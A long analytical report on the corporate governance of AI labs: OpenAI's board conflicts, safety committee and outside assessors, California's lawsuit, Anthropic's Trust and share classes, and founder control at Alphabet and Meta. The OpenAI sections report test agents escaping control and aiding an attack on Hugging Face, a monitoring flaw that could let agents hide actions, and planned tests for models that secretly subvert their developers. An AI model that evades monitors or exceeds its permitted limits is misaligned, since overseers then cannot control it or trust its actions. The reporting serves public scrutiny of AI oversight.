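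Balesni's account matters most for the board. If directors were talking to him about a safety problem, they had a source inside the company other than its executives. His dismissal could make other employees less willing to talk to directors, even if he did break a rule. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Kolter's committee could ask to see the investigation's evidence and compare it with the letter. That would also give employees a reason to believe the company's denial, which now rests on the word of the managers who defended the dismissals.

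### Directors with stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit revealed that several OpenAI directors and executives have financial interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. Critics collected the main examples in *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the first year under the agreements:

| Company | Its dealings with OpenAI | Who has an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a maker of AI chips | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the California agreement | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares |
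| Helion, a fusion energy company | Talks over buying electricity | Altman owns about $1.7 billion |
| Sierra, which sells AI customer service | A "Frontier Partner" of OpenAI | Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, is its chief executive |

In total, Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Critics call this "a pattern of self-dealing". The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

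These holdings do not show that OpenAI made bad deals. A developer that is short of computing power has good reason to buy chips from several suppliers, and Cerebras might have won the contract anyway. The law would also probably protect the decision. Seven directors had votes when OpenAI signed the contract, and only Altman and D'Angelo are reported to own Cerebras shares. If the other five knew of those interests and approved the deal in good faith, a court would have little reason to examine its terms.

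Much therefore depends on whether Altman and D'Angelo abstained, which the critics do not establish. Abstaining would solve only part of the problem. The chief executive and the president both own Cerebras shares, and they lead the management that informs directors about computing needs and competing offers. A director who relies on that information could vote for a deal that favours Altman even if Altman himself abstains. The board could reduce this risk by having someone with no stake in any supplier compare the offers.

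The holdings could also affect safety decisions. If OpenAI trains more and larger models, Cerebras sells more chips and Helion may sell more electricity, so a long pause in training would hurt both. A director's investments in suppliers create a temptation separate from that of shareholders' returns, and the ordinary duty of loyalty has to cover it.

The share sale may improve disclosure, because US securities rules require a company that goes public to report significant dealings with its directors and executives. Investors and the public would then learn about these deals from a document that OpenAI is legally liable for, without waiting for another lawsuit.

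### Does the critics' report card hold up?

The report card grades OpenAI on how well it has kept its promises. Some of its criticisms concern things the agreements require, while others are complaints about the agreements themselves.

| Criticism | What the agreements require | Did OpenAI comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Only two of eleven Foundation directors stay off the company's board | A second such director within a year | Yes, about six weeks early |
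| Directors have interests in OpenAI's business partners | An independent majority, with the company's board judging independence | Possibly; it depends on how the board judged each director |
| OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | No breach of the wording |
| OpenAI dissolved safety teams | The Foundation must keep the SSC and give it enough staff and resources | Unclear, because a team's closure does not show what the SSC has |

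The critics concede that OpenAI met the minimum on the overlap between the boards, but argue that it ignored the intent. They say Christiano was appointed at the last minute, though by their own count this was about six weeks before the deadline. Their argument is a strong objection to the deal Bonta and Jennings made, but it does not show that OpenAI broke it.

The mission statement is a similar case. OpenAI dropped a word from it that would have made the mission easier to enforce, but also adopted the mission-only rule for safety decisions and kept the Charter, which lists long-term safety among its principles.

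The claims about safety teams are the least reliable. The critics write that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety systems since the restructuring, but elsewhere on the same page they spread the four closures over roughly two years, a period that began well before the restructuring. They also say that the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, closed right before the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, dates the change to the end of July, after the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denies disbanding the team at all.

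The better-supported account is still worrying. According to the Financial Times report, OpenAI made senior staff in separate teams responsible for particular dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, as part of "streamlining" ahead of the share sale. Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of safety and its ethics lead had also recently left. Splitting up the work could put experts closer to the models they assess, but it could also leave nobody responsible for the overall risk when the SSC most needed a single assessment of it.

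A tool detected suspicious activity in June and staff let the test continue, so the critics' claim that the agents escaped "undetected" is wrong. Letting the test continue is arguably worse than missing the activity, because better monitoring tools would not prevent that decision.

OpenAI's most likely breach is giving the SSC too few resources. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the committee would have to be well resourced to be effective, and part-time directors cannot inspect training runs themselves. To judge compliance, an outsider would need to know how many people work for the committee, whether any of them report to it alone, and how often it has asked for changes. The attorneys general can ask about all of this at their regular meetings with OpenAI.

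### California sues the Foundation as well

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November. His suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it put growth ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, and had strengthened its safeguards. He said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's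 *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The complaint also suggests that the 2025 agreement has not kept the state well informed. The agreement provides for quarterly meetings, but Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the meetings did little to help him once the questions became hostile. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI had promised in September to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states that is also demanding more information.

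California supports its complaint against the Foundation partly by quoting a warning about a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The complaint credits the warning to current and former OpenAI employees, and the words match a sentence in the statement Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board.

Bonta is suing for a court order that would require OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, including models it never releases. The SSC has not visibly imposed such a requirement. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have argued that the safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times, and OpenAI has suggested releasing AI widely to distribute it. That approach does not cover unreleased models such as the prototype that helped attack Hugging Face, which nobody outside OpenAI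 could use.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as assessors. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

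| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves contacts with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
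| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to the events of July. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not try to do so even in demanding tests, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. A release committee might never examine the third claim, which concerns what models do before their public release.

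Depending on the task, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to some researchers. None of them can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and the company's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such programmes exist yet. The approval rule would particularly hinder an employee who wanted to report a manager, especially so soon after three colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing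 information.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

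These terms improve on those of a trial in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the two groups could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

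*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that name no outside body to settle disputes over whether information is confidential. Apollo's remedy is publicity, which may be enough to deter an unreasonable request because readers would see that OpenAI had removed evidence. Publicity works less well if OpenAI narrows the assessment at the start, since evaluators cannot report what they never saw. METR had asked to study internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but got one training run to study, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion.

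thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers agree that OpenAI has retreated. Balesni recalls asking colleagues, as outside evaluators haggled over small improvements in access, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Goodfire's independence is also open to question. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

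**Reporting to the board.** The terms that thezvi quotes do not mention a report to the SSC or to either board. If the assessors' full findings go only to the company's researchers and executives, directors will again depend on management to tell them about problems in its own work. Kolter and Christiano could ask to see every report before OpenAI removes anything from it. The company could hardly object that the reports are confidential, because Kolter already has a right to the safety information that its own directors receive. The request would be most valuable in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI plan to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

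## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the company's directors, and most of the board's members are themselves directors of the company. Anthropic gave this job to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Anthropic also gave its seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything the Trust does not decide.

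### The design of 2023

All seven founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation but thought this was not enough. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the status permits directors to weigh the public interest but gives them no incentive to do so, because they still answer only to shareholders and companies often pay them in stock. People whom a dangerous AI system might harm have no contract with the company, so they cannot demand payment for the risk, much as a factory's neighbours cannot charge it for pollution.

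Anthropic responded by creating the Trust, a shareholder with a different interest. It is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue an aim instead of benefiting particular people. It shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic wanted the trustees for extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. For example, it wanted them to make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

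Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues explain that trustees serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees reconsider them often. The short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee quietly for doing too little or causing too much trouble.

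Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five trustees. The only one of the five still serving in October 2026 was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the company names that field first when describing the trustees' expertise. thezvi calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can make up for this by appointing directors who understand the technology, but they would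 need some expertise themselves to notice that a director had misjudged a model.

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, and the Trust had that right by the time of the October 2026 prospectus. The board has since grown to seven seats, so a majority is now four. Anthropic said it delayed the Trust's majority because it might need to correct an experimental design and because young companies work better with fewer people to consult. The delay meant that the Trust had the least influence while Anthropic was taking its first billions from Amazon and Google.

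### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes its structure as "novel". It divides the common stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes | No end date; not convertible |
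| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general votes | None | No end date |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | None | After fewer than three founders remain |
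| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None | With Class F |

The founders' share gains votes as Anthropic sells more Class A stock. If Class A holders have 8 billion votes, the founders' share carries about 8.03 billion. Class N stock keeps Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, from using their large holdings to influence shareholder votes. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N stock, so whoever runs the fund gains no votes from it.

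The Trust can elect four of the seven directors even though the founders have a majority of the votes, because only the Trust votes on those four seats. The founders' votes count in the election of the other three directors and on the proposals, mergers and charter changes that come before shareholders generally.

Mergers and charter changes need approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the founders and the Trust's four directors can each block a sale of Anthropic or an end to its status as a public benefit corporation. Unless the charter requires a larger majority, the founders have enough votes to approve ending that status, so the main obstacle would be the four directors.

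thezvi calls one of the Trust's four board seats "trickier" than the rest. If the Trust could not rely on that seat, it would have only three reliable seats out of seven and could not count on winning a board vote.

### Two votes, worked through

Suppose shareholders vote on a proposal to publish every safety test, and holders of 90% of the Class A votes support it. Class A has 49.9% of all votes, so the proposal gets about 44.9% (0.9 × 49.9%). If the founders cast their 50.1% against it, the proposal fails.

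Even 90% support would be hard to reach against united founders, because they also own Class A stock. They would keep about 22% of that class after the offering, or about 3.2% each, according to Astera's Russian-language report *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. If all seven also voted this stock against the proposal, support could reach at most 78% of Class A, or 38.9% of the total vote. In a general vote, the seven founders together have about 61%.

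In the second vote, the founders disagree. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and an ordinary decision needs a majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct the whole 50.1%. The other three could still vote their own Class A stock with the public, but they would lose even if every other shareholder joined them. Together they would have about 87% of Class A, or 43.5% of the total vote, while the four founders in the majority own less than 13% of the class.

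Dario Amodei cannot direct the founders' share alone. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is also one of the seven founders. If the two vote together, they need two of the other five to win.

Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, reports that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority. Public shareholders decide a matter only when the founders cannot reach even a simple majority. The founders' votes are then generally divided in the same proportion as the Class A vote, provided enough Class A holders take part. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three on a proposal that 60% of Class A supports, the founders' votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

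### When the founders can overrule the Trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board, after which the trustees would in effect have been bargaining with their own appointees. Finally, under a "failsafe" provision, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust's power grew.

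The 2026 structure gives the founders and employees a central part in overruling the Trust. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. If so, the founders' 50.1% of the vote is not enough by itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employees' stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The cover of the filing restricts Class E to "certain limited matters", and the summaries in Financial Express and NDTV Profit omit both the matters and the majority required. These accounts leave unclear how many employee votes the founders need and whether holders of Class A must also approve.

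If the threshold were half of the Class E votes, the founders could probably overrule the Trust whenever most of the staff sided with them. If it were 90%, a small group of worried employees could protect the Trust. thezvi also reports that Class E votes are allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock employees have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who have given up part of their financial interest. It probably also favours early employees, who had the most stock to pledge and have worked with the founders longest.

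The change matters for an objection from the other side. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, examines for-profit companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. In June, an article on the paper, *Harvard Law* (2026), described Anthropic as about to sell "a safety mission Wall Street can veto". This was a reasonable description of the failsafe, because large investors might together have formed the supermajority needed to weaken the Trust. If the founders' share counts in any vote to override the Trust, as thezvi's account implies, outside investors can no longer weaken it without the founders, who are also the people best placed to overrule it.

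### After most of the founders leave

The founders' share has no end date as long as at least three of them qualify. To qualify, a founder must keep a minimum amount of stock, which Lichtenberg reports can be as little as 2% of their current holding. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would not affect their votes in Founder LLC.

If only three founders remained, two of them could direct the 50.1% in an ordinary vote. Anthropic's claim that it spreads control over seven people therefore describes the arrangement at the start but may not describe it later.

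If fewer than three qualifying founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, according to Libnanews. When that period ends, Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it, about eighteen months after the number of founders first fell below three. The share can end sooner in other ways, for instance if the founders dissolve Founder LLC. Class E ends at the same time as the share, and employees then lose their part in overruling the Trust.

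The Trust keeps its share and still elects most of the board. Class A shareholders decide general matters and elect the remaining directors. thezvi concludes that the Trust will then run Anthropic. This is probably right about the Trust's position on the board, but its powers could still be amended under separate conditions, and the founders could no longer block investors who wanted to weaken the Trust.

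Anthropic has prepared a further defence for that period. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. These staggered terms make little difference to who controls the board while the Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust lost the right to elect directors, in which case shareholders would elect all seven, in groups of three, two and two. A hostile buyer could then win at most three seats at the first annual meeting and would have to wait a year for a majority. Directors would also still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

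These arrangements may come too late to matter much. thezvi expects the founders' share to last well past the point by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the founders will still hold their 50.1% when the company makes its most important decisions.

### Is the Trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had not published the Trust's details and that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. It added that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

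A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found more protection in the company's charter than the critic had expected. As the critic read it, the Trust's stock would last until the trustees chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers before then. That is hard to reconcile with Morley and his co-authors' account, in which a supermajority of shareholders could change those powers. The charter also gave the Trust five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes. Five days is very little time for part-time trustees to find and appoint new directors. The critic would have preferred notice of much smaller sales, starting at 2% of the votes.

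Under the terms in the October 2026 prospectus, the Trust now has the right to elect most of the board, and investors who dislike its directors cannot vote them out. This resolves part of the 2024 complaint. If, for example, the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei had hidden a serious danger in a new model, they could not dismiss him themselves, but they could try to persuade the four directors they elected and replace any who disagreed. Those four could then outvote the other three and appoint a new chief executive.

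The founders could not reverse this with their 50.1%, because shareholders do not choose the chief executive and Founder LLC has no vote on the Trust's directors. They could ask employees to help them overrule the Trust, or resign and invite employees to follow. The threat of mass resignation defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they also hold the Class E votes, which gives them a second way to put pressure on the Trust. The trustees would need the support of much of the staff before they acted, and that would be difficult to win without the chief executive finding out.

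During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. He could point out that Anthropic's directors must take shareholders' interests into account, whereas OpenAI's had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. His answer was easier to defend in 2023, when the Trust did not yet elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's directors can now lawfully remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's did, and if they could not, the Trust would be as weak as its critics feared.

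The rules on who can sue the trustees give them a reason not to use their powers. Morley and colleagues write that the company can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but they name no one who could sue on the public's behalf. Trustees may therefore have to defend themselves against investors if they hold up a profitable model, but are unlikely to be sued for never using their powers. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can act if the nonprofit neglects its mission.

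The Trust has much clearer legal powers than it did in 2024, but the last of that year's complaints still stands. The Trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management on any decision, including the company's 2026 change to its pledge to pause development. The trustees may have objected in private, and if they choose directors carefully, they may rarely need an open dispute.

The creation of the founders' share was one occasion for doing so. It required a new charter, so the directors must have agreed to give seven executives and researchers a majority of the general votes. The directors may have thought the founders would protect the mission better than public investors would. If the trustees asked for anything in return, such as a higher threshold for overruling them, that would be useful evidence of their influence.

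### Seven founders in place of the market

Anthropic defends founder control mainly by pointing to the founders themselves. According to The Straits Times, it says the seven are well suited to look after its mission and describes its culture as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking". The seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. Anthropic also argues that public shareholders would press for faster growth without knowing what the company knows about its models.

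The founders also had few votes of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes in decades for a founder still serving as chief executive at an IPO.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that this structure could lead to choices that hurt the company financially, even over the long term, and lower the value of Class A stock. Holders of that stock will generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic also warns, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors, and that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

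Fried thinks investors are right to worry about guardians they cannot remove. His example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose parent company, Unilever, had accepted an independent board for the brand. Fortune (2026) reports that after boycotts in July 2021 over a dispute involving the brand, Unilever lost $20–26 billion in market value over several months, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money. Fried told the magazine that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the damage to Unilever. Unilever sells many other brands, so the dispute probably explains only part of the fall. His general point is still sound, because people who bear none of the consequences of a decision may weigh it badly.

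The founders would bear some of the financial loss if their decisions harmed the company. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth almost $18 billion at $74, the middle of the price range in Anthropic's offering. A founder who gave away 80% would still have about $3.6 billion. This stake makes them less likely to harm the company carelessly, but it also gives them a strong financial interest, which the trustees lack, in releasing profitable models.

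Investors have often done well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Extra votes may not have caused the difference, since the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. The figures also measure only returns, not whether founders keep a promise to the public.

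The stronger objection is that the founders' share gives them more power than the mission requires. Public investors could not vote out the Trust's four directors even without that share. The share also gives the founders control over the other three seats, a veto over mergers and charter changes, and a leading part in any attempt to overrule the Trust. The veto protects the mission, because without it a buyer might gather enough votes to abolish the Trust. But Anthropic could have let the founders veto changes to the Trust without letting them initiate such changes. The present arrangement relies on at least four of the seven founders, who are long-standing colleagues, being willing to accept a Trust decision they think is wrong.

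Public shareholders had no say in who belongs to Founder LLC. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder", but Protos notes that he is not a member.

### The board and its committees

Daniela Amodei chairs the board and Dario Amodei is a director. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director and can speak for the outside directors when the chair is an executive. Most of the directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees.

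Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, which proposes candidates for the board. The Trust's power has therefore made it easier for a founder to influence who joins the board. Her influence is probably greatest over the three seats that the founders' share decides, since the Trust can make its own choice for the other four.

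Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump. Novartis must prove its drugs are safe before it can sell them, so Narasimhan has useful experience for judging evidence from safety tests. But neither man comes from AI research, and Narasimhan also has Novartis to run, so they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators tell them.

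The committee also lacks the outside support that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has from two attorneys general. Anthropic's committee is part of an ordinary company board, and under Delaware law a board can generally change or dissolve the committees it creates. If Narasimhan and Liddell wanted to delay a model against the founders' wishes, their best protection would be the support of the Trust's directors, who can outvote the other directors.

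### What the listing changed

According to Astera, Anthropic planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and existing holders planned to sell another 24 million. At $74 a share, the company would raise about $59 billion and each founder would receive about $250 million. Before the sale, Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic by far the most valuable public benefit corporation. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

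Public shareholders gained little voting power, but they can more easily sue over how the directors balance profit against the public interest. Plaintiffs now need $2 million of stock to bring such a suit, or about 27,000 shares at $74 each. A suit would still be more likely to force Anthropic to explain a decision than to reverse it.

Anthropic still needs investors' money despite its founders' control. Thezvi estimates that it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and will need more. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Even with the proceeds of the share sale, it would have less than a quarter of what it has promised to pay, so most of the money must come from customers, lenders or further sales of stock. If the Trust's directors held back an important model for a year, shareholders could not vote them out, but they could sell their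 shares. A lower share price would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' stock just when the directors needed the staff's support.

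## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: laboratories without an independent mission body

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's charity, which can choose directors for reasons other than profit. One or two founders hold most of the votes in the company that owns each laboratory. DeepMind's founders saw part of this problem early and spent years trying to limit Google's control.

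### DeepMind asks for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400–650 million. DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed but never announced the board's members. An ethics board gives weak protection if the buyer chooses who sits on it and keeps its conclusions private.

Most public knowledge of the later negotiations comes from journalists, not from contracts. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups as two of the options that DeepMind's leaders had proposed. According to The Verge Today, the founders reasoned that no single company should control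 AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. That account comes from unnamed people, as reported by the Journal's Parmy Olson.

If this account is accurate, it complicates the fear of DeepMind that led Musk to help found OpenAI, because DeepMind's leaders were themselves asking for a structure that would reduce Google's control. A nonprofit-style DeepMind would have been harder for Google's shareholders to direct, but it could still have concentrated power in its founders unless outsiders appointed its directors.

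DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that its talks with Google about greater independence were over. Google had paid for the laboratory's large losses, wanted to make money from its research, and had little reason to give way. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. By 2021 Google had owned DeepMind for seven years, and there was no charity or trust above the laboratory that could insist on a different arrangement. Its researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they would have needed another backer willing to cover the same losses.

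Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board may well stop a harmful project that no senior executive supports, but it is much less likely to stop one that Google's leaders want, because most of its members work for them. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis now runs the laboratory as part of Google, and the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has final authority over it.

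### Two founders at Alphabet, one at Meta

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of Alphabet's votes. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Page at 27.4% and Brin at 25.3%. Almost all of their votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares carry none. The founders' voting shares make up about 6% of all Alphabet stock, but this figure excludes any Class C shares they own.

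Alphabet pays its employees in Class C stock, so it can issue new shares to them every year without reducing the founders' voting power (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, 2026).

Neither founder alone holds a majority of Alphabet's votes. If they disagreed and all shares were voted, Page would need 22.6 of the remaining 47.3 percentage points to win, and Brin would need 24.7. Outside shareholders can decide a contested vote only if the founders disagree or one does not vote. When Page and Brin agree, they can replace the whole board, because shareholders elect all ten directors every year and can remove them without cause. Both are directors, but neither has run the company since December 2019. The board can dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

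Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, has about 61% of the votes, a majority without any other shareholder's support. Shareholders who want each share to carry an equal vote put his economic stake at 14%, in a supporting statement quoted in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the other eleven directors as independent. Their leader, the former diplomat Robert Kimmitt, can call board meetings and add items to the agenda without Zuckerberg's consent. Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the eleven could lawfully overrule Zuckerberg on a model's release or dismiss him as chief executive. But he could then use his votes to elect a different board at or before the next annual meeting.

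Zuckerberg's votes already make Meta's directors much less dependent on other investors. In May 2026 John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won 82.7% of the votes for his seat on the board. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* estimates that he would have won about 44.6% without Zuckerberg's shares.

Founder control of this kind is becoming common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

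### Which directors oversee advanced AI

Neither Alphabet nor Meta has a standing committee devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. Alphabet assigns the subject to the full board, which also oversees strategy, lawsuits, acquisitions and data privacy.

Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee met once that year. It can investigate whatever it considers necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees. This is a stronger right to information than Anthropic's trustees had under their 2023 terms. Unlike those of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its listed duties do not include halting a model, so it would probably have to take a proposal to halt one to the full board.

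The committee's three members are Roger Ferguson and Marty Chávez, who both work for investment firms, and Robin Washington, a senior executive at the software company Salesforce. The same three make up the audit committee, which met thirteen times in 2025. Alphabet's board also has eminent scientists, including the computer scientist John Hennessy and the chemical engineer Frances Arnold, but they sit on the committee that nominates directors. Any director may attend any committee's meetings, so Hennessy could still question staff about a model.

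Meta splits oversight between two committees set up in June 2025. The audit and privacy committee checks whether products, including generative AI, comply with the law. These checks help with known harms, but a model can have a dangerous new ability that no law yet covers.

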